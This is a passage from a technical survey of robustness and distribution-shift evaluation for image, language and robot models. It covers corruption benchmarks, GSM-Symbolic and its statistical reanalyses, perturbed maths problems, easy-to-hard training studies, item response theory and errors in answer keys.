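Photographs are easy to perturb by degrees. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich set the pattern in the late 2010s with ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as noise and blur to ImageNet photographs at five severities each. For each corruption type $c$, they add up a classifier's error rates $E$ over the severities $s$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

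$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The final score is the average over corruption types, and lower is better. Dividing by a baseline puts the corruptions on a common scale, since severity 3 of blur may do far more damage than severity 3 of noise. It also makes the score depend on AlexNet, the old network used as the baseline, because a corruption that AlexNet happened to handle well has a small denominator and therefore counts for more.

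A classifier can do well on this score just by being accurate on clean images. The relative version subtracts each model's clean error rate from each of its error rates on corrupted images, in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 20% on clean images and 30%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 60% at the five severities, while the baseline has 45% on clean images and 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 90% at the same severities. The ordinary score is 215/375, or 0.57. The relative score is 115/150, or 0.77, so part of the classifier's advantage in the ordinary score comes from its higher accuracy on clean images.

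### Finding where a classifier first fails

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, replaced simple corruptions with an image generator. They chose 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes of style or weather, such as pencil sketch, cartoon, snow and fog. For each combination they trained a small set of extra weights, $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$, which they add to the generator's own weights $\theta$ with a multiplier $s$:

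$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

At $s = 0$ the generator produces an ordinary image of the class, and a larger $s$ gives, for example, deeper snow. The extra weights are active only in the last 75% of the generation steps, which keeps the image's layout roughly constant as $s$ rises.

An image's failure point is the lowest severity $s$ at which a classifier gets it wrong. Failures accumulated gradually as snow became more severe, but in the cartoon style most came suddenly at around $s = 1.5$, perhaps because the classifiers switched to ImageNet's "comic book" class. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer beat the other architectures at low severity but did worse than them at high severity, a reversal that an average over severities would hide. Because $s$ is not on a common scale across types of change, failure points in snow and cartoons are not comparable.

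A strong edit can also destroy the object that the classifier has to recognise. Dünkel and colleagues labelled a set of generated images by hand and used it to test automatic filters. A filter based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, removed 90% of the images that no longer showed the right class, but also 36% of the valid ones. Many of those valid images were hard, so removing them made classifiers look more robust than they were. Using no filter had the opposite effect. A combination of four similarity measures removed 88% of the bad images and only 12% of the valid ones. Based on a user study, the researchers estimated that about 1% of the images in the final benchmark show the wrong class.

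### Typing errors and paraphrases

In text, severity can be measured as the share of words with a typing error, as in the TinyStories experiment described earlier. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) cites work in which even changing the letter case or the separator between parts of a prompt drastically altered models' outputs. Random typos can also change the correct answer, for example by turning "not" into "now" or 15 into 16, so evaluators should leave negations and digits unchanged.

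Paraphrases need closer checking because the whole sentence changes. Reworded instructions were among the mildest changes in the robot benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy (the model that controls the arm), fell from 97.1% to 94.6%, and that of another policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, stayed at 93.3%.

These results may not reflect robust language understanding, because the same researchers noticed that some high-scoring policies moved the arm in nearly the same way when the instruction was a string of meaningless tokens. Paraphrasing an instruction has no effect on a policy that ignores it. Evaluators therefore also need edits that should change the model's behaviour, to confirm that it uses the part of the input they are editing.

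### New names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) varies the names and numbers in questions from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems that many models may have seen in training. The researchers turned 100 questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each. They set conditions on the variables to keep the problems sensible, such as requiring whole-number answers, and used a formula to recompute each answer. They read ten random variants per template and reviewed any question that fewer than two models solved.

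They also built a harsher test, GSM-NoOp, by adding a clause that seems relevant but has no bearing on the answer. These are the scores of five of their 25 models, in percent:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Added irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
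| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Scores stayed close to the original when only the names changed, and fell more when the numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

### Were the small drops real?

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Desi Ivanova and two co-authors objected to how Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether 50 scores on new variants differed from the original score. The test treated the original score as exact, but that score comes from only 100 questions, so it has a margin of error too. When the test allows for this, as Ivanova and her co-authors proposed, the drops are no longer statistically significant.

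Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasised how much scores varied among the 50 sets of variants, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. That spread is no larger than chance would produce. If each of the 100 answers in a set independently had a 79.1% chance of being right, the standard deviation between sets would be 4.1 points. The observed standard deviation was 3.0 points, which is lower because the model nearly always solves some templates and nearly always fails others.

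In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that independent draws are the wrong model for reasoning. Someone who understands a question should solve every version that differs only in the names, so any variation is evidence of a fault. They showed that Gemma2-9B did not meet this standard, but accepted that the accuracy drops they reported are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Their results show that the model's answers are unstable when names change, which matters to anyone relying on it. They don't show that accuracy is lower on new variants, which is the claim the critics disputed. The researchers also concede that people don't fully meet the standard, although they expect human slips on such questions to be very rare.

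Długosz and colleagues reran the experiment on 20 of the models. They used a regression that gives each template its own baseline difficulty and resampled whole templates to estimate the uncertainty. Eight models showed a significant change, without correction for multiple testing. Chance alone would produce about one, so some of the drops are probably real. The other 12 models may also have been affected, because 100 templates are too few to detect a small drop reliably.

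Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had widened the number ranges slightly to get enough valid variants, and judged the effect on arithmetic to be negligible. When Długosz and colleagues controlled for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models. For those four, harder arithmetic may explain part of what looked like a failure of reasoning.

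Figures from the original study suggest how large that part could be for one model. Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of its written calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new variants. If an answer takes four calculations, the model gets all four right 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% on the variants. This difference accounts for about 2 of the 8 points it lost. The estimate fits the regression, in which number size explained little of the drop for the closely related gemma-2-9b. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for gemma-2-9b's drop other than patterns learned from the training data. But the drop was no longer statistically significant when they reworded the worked examples in the prompt, so sensitivity to format remains a possible explanation.

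The reanalysis covers only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, none of them recent. Successor benchmarks treat number size as a separate variable. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes one with six levels of number size, which lets an evaluator see where larger numbers begin to affect results.

### Clauses that should not matter

The drops on GSM-NoOp are too large to be statistical noise. In one of its questions, Oliver picked kiwis on three days, and "five of them were a bit smaller than average". Llama3-8B and o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. The drops show a lack of robustness only if the added clauses really are irrelevant.

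*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tested GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Since the original clauses were not public, Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. Some of them changed the problem, such as one saying that officials had later reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which plausibly lowers his total. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged only 117 of the clauses to be irrelevant. With all 945 clauses, the drop was almost the same as in the original study. With only the 117, each model lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these losses was distinguishable from zero.

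So ambiguous clauses can produce a drop as large as the one Mirzadeh and colleagues reported, but they may not have caused that drop. The kiwi clause is hardly ambiguous. Another of the original questions was about what Liam should pay "now", and it included the detail that prices had been 10% lower the year before. The model o1-preview applied the 10% anyway, which is clearly a mistake.

The audit may also have made the test too easy. A clause that misleads a language model during the audit will probably mislead one during the test, so the filter could remove clauses that the test should include because they mislead models but any person would dismiss them. A second audit by Opus kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two audits agreed only weakly. The test also has only 117 items, so even if a model had failed none of them, its true failure rate could be as high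 as 2.5% at 95% confidence. Human readers would judge relevance better, and they would have few clauses to read.

### Small edits that change the solution

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses edits that should change what the model does. Twelve doctoral students each wrote some of the edits, producing two versions of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. The original method still solves the simple version, but the hard version needs a different method even though it looks almost the same as the original problem. Every edit changed the answer, so a model that repeated a memorised answer would be wrong. A second annotator checked each new answer.

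In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the question is how likely they are to sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a fixed order, and the second presenter must sit next to both of the others. The second presenter is in the middle in a third of the cases where the three sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the hard version as the original problem and answered 1/12.

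| Model | Original (%) | Simple edit (%) | Hard edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The simple edits are the cleaner test. They hardly changed the strongest models' scores, but most other models lost a few points, mainly on problems from the MATH training split. In an extreme case, MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 7.3% of their simple edits, while on problems from the test split it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the edits. This pattern suggests memorisation, and it shows why evaluators should separate items the model may have trained on from those it has not.

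Accuracy falls on the hard edits both because the new problems are harder and because they are unfamiliar. To separate these causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to applying the old method where it no longer worked, though these shares are rough because the samples are so small. A better control would be a set of unrelated problems as difficult as the edited ones. If a model that scored 78% on the edited problems also scored 78% on these, the resemblance to a familiar problem would not have hurt it.

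A method that selects test data far away in embedding space would miss these edited problems, although models do much worse on them. When Huang and colleagues used an embedding model to match each edited problem to its original among all 279, the original nearly always ranked first, even for the hard edits.

### Changes before and during a robot's task

A robot's surroundings can change while it works, unlike a question or photograph that a model is processing. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* therefore has 22 static shifts, which are set before the robot starts and stay fixed, and 20 runtime shifts, which begin partway through the attempt. A static shift may put an object in an unusual place, for example, and a runtime shift may move it after the robot has begun to reach for it.

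Across 17 policies tested on eight simulated tasks, success rates without any change ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. Static shifts lowered them by 25 to 42 percentage points, and runtime shifts by 17 to 33. The policy FastWAM succeeded more often than $\pi_{0.5}$ under normal conditions (97.8% compared with 93.3%) but less often under runtime shifts (70.1% compared with 73.8%).

The same kind of change can have very different effects depending on whether it is present from the start or introduced during an attempt. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when an object's destination was in an unusual position from the start, but in only 29.2% when the destination moved during the attempt. Camera changes had the opposite pattern, with 6.3% success when they were present from the start and 60.8% when they came later. One possible reason is that a late camera change leaves the robot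 with a normal view for the first part of the task.

For a robot, preserving the correct answer means keeping the task possible. Reviewers went through all 1,648 shifted tasks six times, watching videos of a policy attempting each one, and corrected or removed the invalid ones. High success rates can also show that a task is still possible. Under one static shift, two of the 17 policies succeeded in 72% and 87% of attempts, so the task was possible even though the other 15 succeeded in 5% or fewer.

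That check fails for some of the combined shifts. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 87.5% of attempts under one static shift and 99.2% under another. If the two shifts caused failures independently, it should succeed in about 87% of attempts under both together, but it succeeded in 12.9%. The other four policies in this experiment scored between 9% and 13%. The researchers read this as evidence that robustness to single changes does not ensure robustness to those changes combined. But a policy that always solved one of the eight tasks and never the other seven would score 12.5%. Five quite different policies all scored close to that, so the combination may have made most of the tasks impossible. The 1,648 reviewed tasks appear to include only single shifts, so the review does not rule this out.

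### Training on the perturbations

A perturbation test measures robustness to the changes its designers chose. Once a benchmark is public, developers can train on the same kinds of change, which can raise the score without making the model more robust in general. Adversarial tests search for the edits that most reduce a particular model's performance, so they measure its worst-case performance rather than its average.

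*LIBERO-Pro2.0* trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on five kinds of change and tested it on the same five kinds in new tasks. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%, mostly because success with obstacles in the robot's path rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. The average gain on the other four kinds was under 9 percentage points. The training helped on new tasks, but the experiment did not test the model on kinds of change absent from that training.

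Comparing another pair of policies in the same benchmark comes closer to testing that. Both are versions of OpenVLA-OFT, and one had extra training on data from LIBERO-Plus, an earlier robustness benchmark for the same robot tasks. Under the static shifts of *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the version with extra training averaged 59.2% and the version without it 59.3%. Under runtime shifts, they averaged 63.8% and 64.3%. In mathematics, Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Phi-3.5 on 10,000 word problems with one added clause that did affect the answer. The model got slightly better at new problems of that kind and worse at problems with two such clauses.

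## Testing on harder examples than the model was trained on

In an easy-to-hard test, evaluators train a model on easy examples and test it on hard ones from the same subject. Correct answers to hard problems are expensive to collect, and sometimes nobody can supply them. If training on easy problems works nearly as well as training on hard ones, developers can do without hard problems in the training data.

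Difficulty is harder to control than length or the number of typing errors because evaluators can't count it. They have to choose a measure, and their choice affects which questions they label as hard. Almost all models also score lower on hard questions, even after training on them, so a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model has failed to generalise.

### Measures of difficulty

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used several human measures of difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating from 1 to 3, the kind of thinking required, the number of reasoning steps, and the length of the question and answer. For example, they called a problem from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) easy if its solution took two or three steps and hard if it took six to eleven. The measures correlated only weakly with each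 other, but Llama-2-70b, their main model, was less accurate on harder questions by every measure.

A program can also generate problems of a chosen difficulty. In *RLVE* (2025), a higher difficulty setting can mean a longer list of numbers to sort, and another program checks the answer. This is strictly a controlled shift, but in tasks like sorting, the property that changes is length.

Another option is to call a task hard if a particular model often fails it. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) split its tasks by the average score of the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over eight attempts. This takes little effort, but it mixes general difficulty with the weaknesses of one model. For example, the images in ImageNet-Hard were selected with the help of one version of CLIP, which had failed on them. When *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared 103 models on these images, that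 version came last.

### The Rasch model

Item response theory (IRT) avoids reliance on a single model. It is a statistical model that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together from right and wrong answers, and testing organisations have long used it for school and university entrance exams. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty:

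$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty}))}$$

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. A model of ability 1 has an expected accuracy of 73% on questions of difficulty 0 and 27% on questions of difficulty 2. Its expected accuracy falls by 46 percentage points although its ability is the same.

Evaluators can also use the formula to estimate a model's ability from easy questions, predict its score on hard ones, and compare that prediction with the actual score, as with the constant-error curve for length. If the model in the example scored 15% at difficulty 2 instead of the predicted 27%, it would be unusually weak on hard questions for a model of its ability.

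When every model answers every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as the number of models that got each one wrong. It therefore adds little to the average failure rate of many models if the evaluator only wants to sort questions into easy and hard groups. It is more useful when models have answered different questions, or when the evaluator wants to know how much harder one question is than another.

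More elaborate versions of the Rasch model have extra parameters. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) adds one for guessing, which matters in multiple-choice tests. With a 25% chance of guessing correctly, the expected scores in the example become 80% and 45%. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tried a version that also allows for questions that even the best models sometimes miss. They went back to the plain Rasch model because this version placed questions that no model had answered correctly near the middle of the difficulty scale. The extra parameter, rather than high difficulty, could account for the failures.

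IRT difficulty depends on which models supplied the answers. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated difficulties for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, once from 99 older models and once from 606 newer ones. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83. If the difficulties had not changed, noise in the estimates would have limited the correlation to 0.97. In the same paper, between 30% and 45% of the questions were noticeably harder or easier for Mixtral, Solar or Yi models than for Llama models of equal ability. The Rasch model assumes that a question has the same difficulty for every model, so its difficulties are averages that may not fit a particular model well.

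### What to compare a low score with

Evaluators need the model's score on hard questions before training to find out whether easy training data helped, and a copy trained on hard questions to find out whether hard data would have helped more. Comparing the two trained models on hard questions gives the target drop, with hard questions as the target domain.

Suppose a model trained on easy questions scores 73% on new easy questions and 27% on hard ones. A copy trained on hard questions scores 30% on the hard ones, and the untuned model scores 20%. The source drop is 46 points but the target drop is only 3, so nearly all of the fall comes from the difficulty of the questions. Easy training also produced 7 of the 10 points that hard training would have produced. Hase and colleagues call this share the supervision gap recovered:

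$$\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Untuned}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Untuned}} = 1-\frac{\text{target drop}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Untuned}}$$

All three scores are on hard test questions. The ratio becomes unreliable when training on hard examples barely helps. If this training raised the score only from 20% to 22%, recoveries of 50% and 100% would differ by just one percentage point on the test.

Calderon and colleagues show why the target drop matters so much in this design. If evaluators test every pair of domains in both directions, the average source drop equals the average target drop, because each domain is the source as often as it is the target. The averages differ when evaluators test mainly from easier to harder domains, as they always do in an easy-to-hard test.

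The source drop and the target drop can differ greatly. Calderon and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 four worked examples from one domain and tested it on others. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, where a model finds the features that a review mentions and judges the opinion of each, its worst source drop was 37.0 points and its worst target drop was 2.4. Among models fine-tuned to generate questions, a model's score on a new domain correlated much more strongly with the score of a model trained on that domain (rank correlation 0.95) than with its own score on its own training domain (−0.28).

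The source drop can also be too small. For fine-tuned models in ordinary sentiment analysis, the worst target drop averaged 17.1 points and the worst source drop 13.2. The average drop in that task was only a few points, so a study that looked at one pair of domains could have reached almost any conclusion.

### Training on one level of difficulty at a time

Kordi and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of how training at one level of difficulty affects performance at other levels. They estimated the difficulty of each question with the Rasch model, using the recorded answers of thousands of models from a public leaderboard, and divided each of six datasets into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest.

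| Dataset | Content | Questions | Questions per bin | Models behind the difficulty estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | school science | 1,170 | 117 | 5,611 |
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 525 | 4,354 |
| GSM8K | grade-school word problems | 1,319 | about 132 | 5,870 |
| MMLU-Pro | academic knowledge | 12,032 | about 1,203 | 4,359 |
| MATH | competition problems, hardest level only | 1,324 | about 132 | 4,437 |
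| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 756 | about 76 | 4,433 |

The difficulty ranking hardly changed when it was estimated from a random quarter of the models. Newer Qwen3 models, which were not used in the estimates, also did worse on each harder bin.

They then fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on a single bin and tested them on the other nine. They repeated this for every bin and compared each score with the model's score before fine-tuning. Gains were largest in bins close to the training bin and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. Far from the training bin, the fine-tuned model was sometimes worse than the original.

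On MMLU-Pro, training Qwen2.5-14B on the easiest tenth of the questions helped with other easy questions, but the benefit had faded by the harder half of the dataset. On BBH, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easy ones. ARC scores hardly changed, whichever difficulty bin was used for training. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across bins, while the Llama models mostly did not.

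The size of a gain depends partly on the difficulty of the test bin, regardless of how the model was trained. Under the Rasch model, a 0.5 increase in ability raises a score of 50% to 62%, but raises 5% to only 8% and 95% to only 97%. A model that improved equally at everything would therefore seem to improve most on questions of medium difficulty. It is safer to compare scores within one test bin, between models trained on different bins.

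This design can't measure the target drop because Kordi and colleagues trained on every question in a bin, which left no unseen questions of the same difficulty for a test. Suppose training on easy questions doesn't raise scores in the hardest bin. If training on other very hard questions would have raised them by 10 points, the easy training failed to transfer. But it's also possible that training on questions of any difficulty wouldn't have helped, which may be the case for ARC. Splitting each bin into a training half and a test half would distinguish these two explanations, but it would make the training sets even smaller.

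The training sets are small. A tenth of GSM8K is about 132 examples, and a tenth of MuSR is about 76. Kordi and colleagues left two other datasets out of their main results because the bins had fewer than 55 examples and the models showed no clear sign of learning from them. Having too few training examples could also explain some of the weak transfer on the smaller datasets. This is less likely for MMLU-Pro, which has about 1,200 examples per bin, so the pattern there is the strongest evidence in the study.

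Small bins also make the results noisy. Each question in a MuSR bin is worth 1.3 points, and the researchers used a single random seed, so small gains and losses on that dataset mean little.

Some losses may come from the form of the training answers. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model fell well below its original score, so they replaced those solutions with correct ones written by Qwen and Llama models where they could get them. The unreplaced solutions were presumably most common among the hardest problems, which would make training on the hardest bins look worse than it is. They also capped test answers at 256 tokens. This could cut off long solutions, so a model might gain or lose points just because fine-tuning changed how much it wrote.

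### Questions that are hard for models and easy for people

IRT difficulty correlated only weakly with human measures of difficulty in most of the datasets. The highest correlation was 0.56, with answer length in MATH, followed by 0.49 with the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. But the correlation with answer length was −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, and the correlation with reasoning steps was −0.08 in MATH.

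In ARC, one third-grade question is in the hardest bin, while an eighth-grade question about the harmful effects of a dam is in the easiest. The third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, and both Llama3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong.

A high-school statistics question from MMLU-Pro suggests how such mismatches can arise. The task is to find the smallest sample that gives a margin of error of at most 2.5 points at 95% confidence. The standard formula gives 1,536.64, which has to be rounded up to 1,537. Because 1,536 is also an option, a model that applies the formula correctly can still choose the wrong answer by rounding down.

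The weak correlations in MATH partly reflect the narrow range of difficulty in the data. MATH problems have human-assigned difficulty levels from 1 to 5, but Kordi and colleagues used only level 5, as the leaderboard does. Human and model difficulty might correlate much more strongly across all five levels.

### Why earlier studies found that easy training data worked

Two studies from 2024 reached more optimistic conclusions. Hase and colleagues trained models on easy or hard questions and tested both on hard ones. They used ten or fewer worked examples in the prompt, or 160 training examples for methods that adjusted weights. Easy data usually produced 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard data did. With examples in the prompt, high-school questions helped models on a college science test as much as college questions did.

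Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used human-graded difficulty in MATH, with levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They also trained a reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, on easy problems only. They then used it to guide reinforcement learning on all problems, so the model practised on hard problems without ever seeing their answers. These are their results for a model with 7 billion parameters:

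| Training | Easy test problems (%) | Hard test problems (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions, levels 1–5 | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
| Worked solutions, levels 1–3 | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Levels 1–3, then reinforcement learning with the reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

Sun and colleagues emphasised that 34.0% was higher than the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all levels. These figures cover all problems, and most of the improvement from reinforcement learning came on the easy ones. The test set has 262 hard problems, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% amounts to three more correct answers. The first two rows give a target drop of −1.2 points, also a difference of three problems. Leaving out the hard solutions did no measurable harm on hard problems, but the model solved so few of them that its accuracy had little room to fall.

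Their stronger evidence is that using the reward model to choose among many sampled solutions helped more on hard problems than on easy ones. In a similar experiment on programming, the average accuracy of Code Llama 34B on interview-level problems rose from 19.4% with one answer to 25.8% with the best of 16, although its training covered only introductory problems. A model that learned to recognise good solutions from easy problems could therefore help on harder problems, even where training on easy solutions had done little for the model that writes the solutions.

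Kordi and colleagues attribute the conflict between their results and those of earlier studies mainly to how the earlier studies measured difficulty. If human ratings don't match difficulty for models, a training set that people call easy contains many questions that are hard for models, so training on it prepares a model for both easy and hard questions. Their ten bins also allow much larger gaps in difficulty than a split into easy and hard, and their six datasets cover more skills than mathematics alone.

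The explanation based on human ratings is incomplete. Hase and colleagues also measured difficulty by the errors of smaller models, and easy data remained effective. *Easy2Hard-Bench* selected models whose difficulty rankings agreed with human judgements, but according to Kordi and colleagues, it still found the best results when training and test difficulty matched.

There is better evidence that the size of the difficulty gap matters, because Hase and colleagues saw the same decline. When they tested on college science questions with examples in the prompt, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gain from college examples, and third-grade examples recovered 57%. By this measure, third-grade examples are still quite useful for a college test.

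The starting models probably matter too. Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model, which had no prior training in following instructions, and they suggest that a few easy examples bring out knowledge that such a model already has. Kordi and colleagues started from models with instruction training and adjusted all their weights over five passes through the data. Such models gain less from seeing how a task works, and heavy training on a narrow set can harm them more. The dispute remains open because nobody has yet varied the starting model, the difficulty measure and the size of the gap separately in one experiment.

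The studies' MATH problems hardly overlap in difficulty. Even Kordi and colleagues' easiest bin consists of level 5 problems, which Sun and colleagues classed as hard.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Kordi and colleagues trained their models to imitate written answers. Much recent training instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward when a program confirms its answer. Results from 2025 and 2026 show that training this way on easy problems can improve performance on harder ones, though the benefit varies a lot between tasks.

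*h1* (2025) joined GSM8K problems into chains that require more steps and trained a model on these alone. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a much harder mathematics competition, rose from 5.10% to 10.52%. AIME has 30 problems, so the model went from solving about 1.5 per attempt to about 3.2. On a version of *GSM-Symbolic* with two added clauses, accuracy rose from 43.08% to 52.00%. Both gains are over an untuned model, so they don't show how much better a model trained on competition problems would have done.

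*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared training schedules that move from easy to hard problems. It reports accuracy at four difficulty levels and at a fifth, harder level labelled out-of-distribution. At the fifth level of Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic, accuracy was 0.1% without training, 9.2% with a balanced mix of levels and 19.2% with the best schedule. At the same level of MATH, the figures were 8.2%, 25.7% and 28.6%.

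The same schedule could succeed on one task and fail on another. The one that reached 19.2% on Countdown reached only 0.7% on the hardest level of Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks. Another schedule's success on easy Blocksworld problems did not carry over to harder ones. It solved every problem at the two easiest levels and none at the two hardest.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the comparison with a hard-trained model. As *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) explains, a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 7.7% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. A copy trained only on such problems may barely improve, which would make the target drop small or negative even if the easy training transferred nothing.

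This may be why studies disagree about which problems are best for training. Kordi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Pikus, Tiwari and Ye in which reinforcement learning on the hardest examples beat training on all of them. But *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* found that training on easy tasks worked slightly better than training on hard ones in BabyAI, a simulated world where an agent follows written instructions. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones beat easy tasks alone by 2.0 points and hard tasks alone by 3.3. "Hard" may mean a success rate of 20% in one study and close to zero in another, and a model has little to learn from when it almost never succeeds. Studies should therefore report how often the model solved the hard problems before training on them.

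### Errors in the answer key

A question with a wrong answer key looks very hard, because models that solve it correctly are marked wrong. Selecting questions by how often models fail them therefore picks out these questions. Suppose 2% of 10,000 questions have wrong keys, and a model fails all 200 of these and 10% of the rest. If an evaluator builds a hard test from the 1,180 failures, 17% of its questions will have wrong keys.

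IRT has the same problem. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* compared its difficulty estimates with an earlier check of the MMLU answer key. The 374 questions flagged as errors had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the others. The third-grade question about the rolling ball shows why it helps to check the key when strong models fail a simple question. Kordi and colleagues did review samples from their hardest bins, and found five wrong keys in the hardest bin of GSM8K, just under 4% of that bin, and no sign of systematic errors in the other datasets.

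Hard questions are also more likely to have wrong answer keys, because fewer people can write or check the answers. When a model is marked wrong on one, reviewers may assume that the question is too difficult for it.

Wrong answer keys distort the source drop more than the target drop. Suppose a model truly solves 80% of both an easy and a hard set, but 20% of the hard set has wrong keys. The model scores 80% on the easy set and 64% on the hard one, which looks like a source drop of 16 points. A hard-trained model also loses marks on the questions with wrong keys, so the errors largely cancel in the target drop. They don't cancel if the hard training data also contain errors, because the hard-trained model then learns from wrong answers. In one experiment by Hase and colleagues, training on easy data gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data once 10% of the easy labels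 and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

As models get stronger, wrong labels or reference answers account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. For the five most accurate models on ImageNet-Hard, *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that 42% to 48% of the errors were on images with a wrong or doubtful label. After correction, the best model's score rose from 42.2% to 55.5%. The ranking changed much less, with no model in the top ten moving by more than one place. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that even in GSM8K, the percentage of flawed questions is higher than the error rate reported for leading models.

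FrontierMath, a set of original problems that can take specialists hours or days, had errors on a much larger scale. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the three easier tiers (43% of the original problems there), and corrected 12 and removed 7 in the hardest tier (38%), so the errors were not concentrated in the hardest tier. If a third of the problems were unsolvable as marked, a solver who made no mistakes would have scored only about 67% on the original version.

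Comparing answers across models can help separate wrong keys from real difficulty. Stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to give the answer in the key on a valid hard question, but often less likely to when the key is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used this pattern to score questions from seven benchmarks, based on the answers of 114 models. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels. The method can't identify a wrong key when no model is able to solve the question, so an expert still needs to work through those questions.

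## Choosing test datasets by low embedding similarity to the training data

An evaluator can also create a distribution shift by choosing existing datasets with low embedding similarity to the training data, instead of changing a named property, as the tests of length, typing errors and difficulty do.

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (NeurIPS 2023), Yuan, Chen and colleagues built the BOSS benchmark largely by choosing test datasets with low embedding similarity to the training data. BOSS covers five language tasks, each with one training dataset and three out-of-distribution test datasets.

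Yuan and colleagues thought the shifts in earlier studies were too easy. Many of those studies trained and tested on very similar datasets, such as IMDb and SST, which both contain film reviews. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023), for example, uses that pair as ID and OOD data. A good score on film reviews from a second source is weak evidence of robustness. Yuan and colleagues also wanted the benchmark to stay challenging, because a test that an ordinary fine-tuned model nearly solves can't show whether a new method is better.

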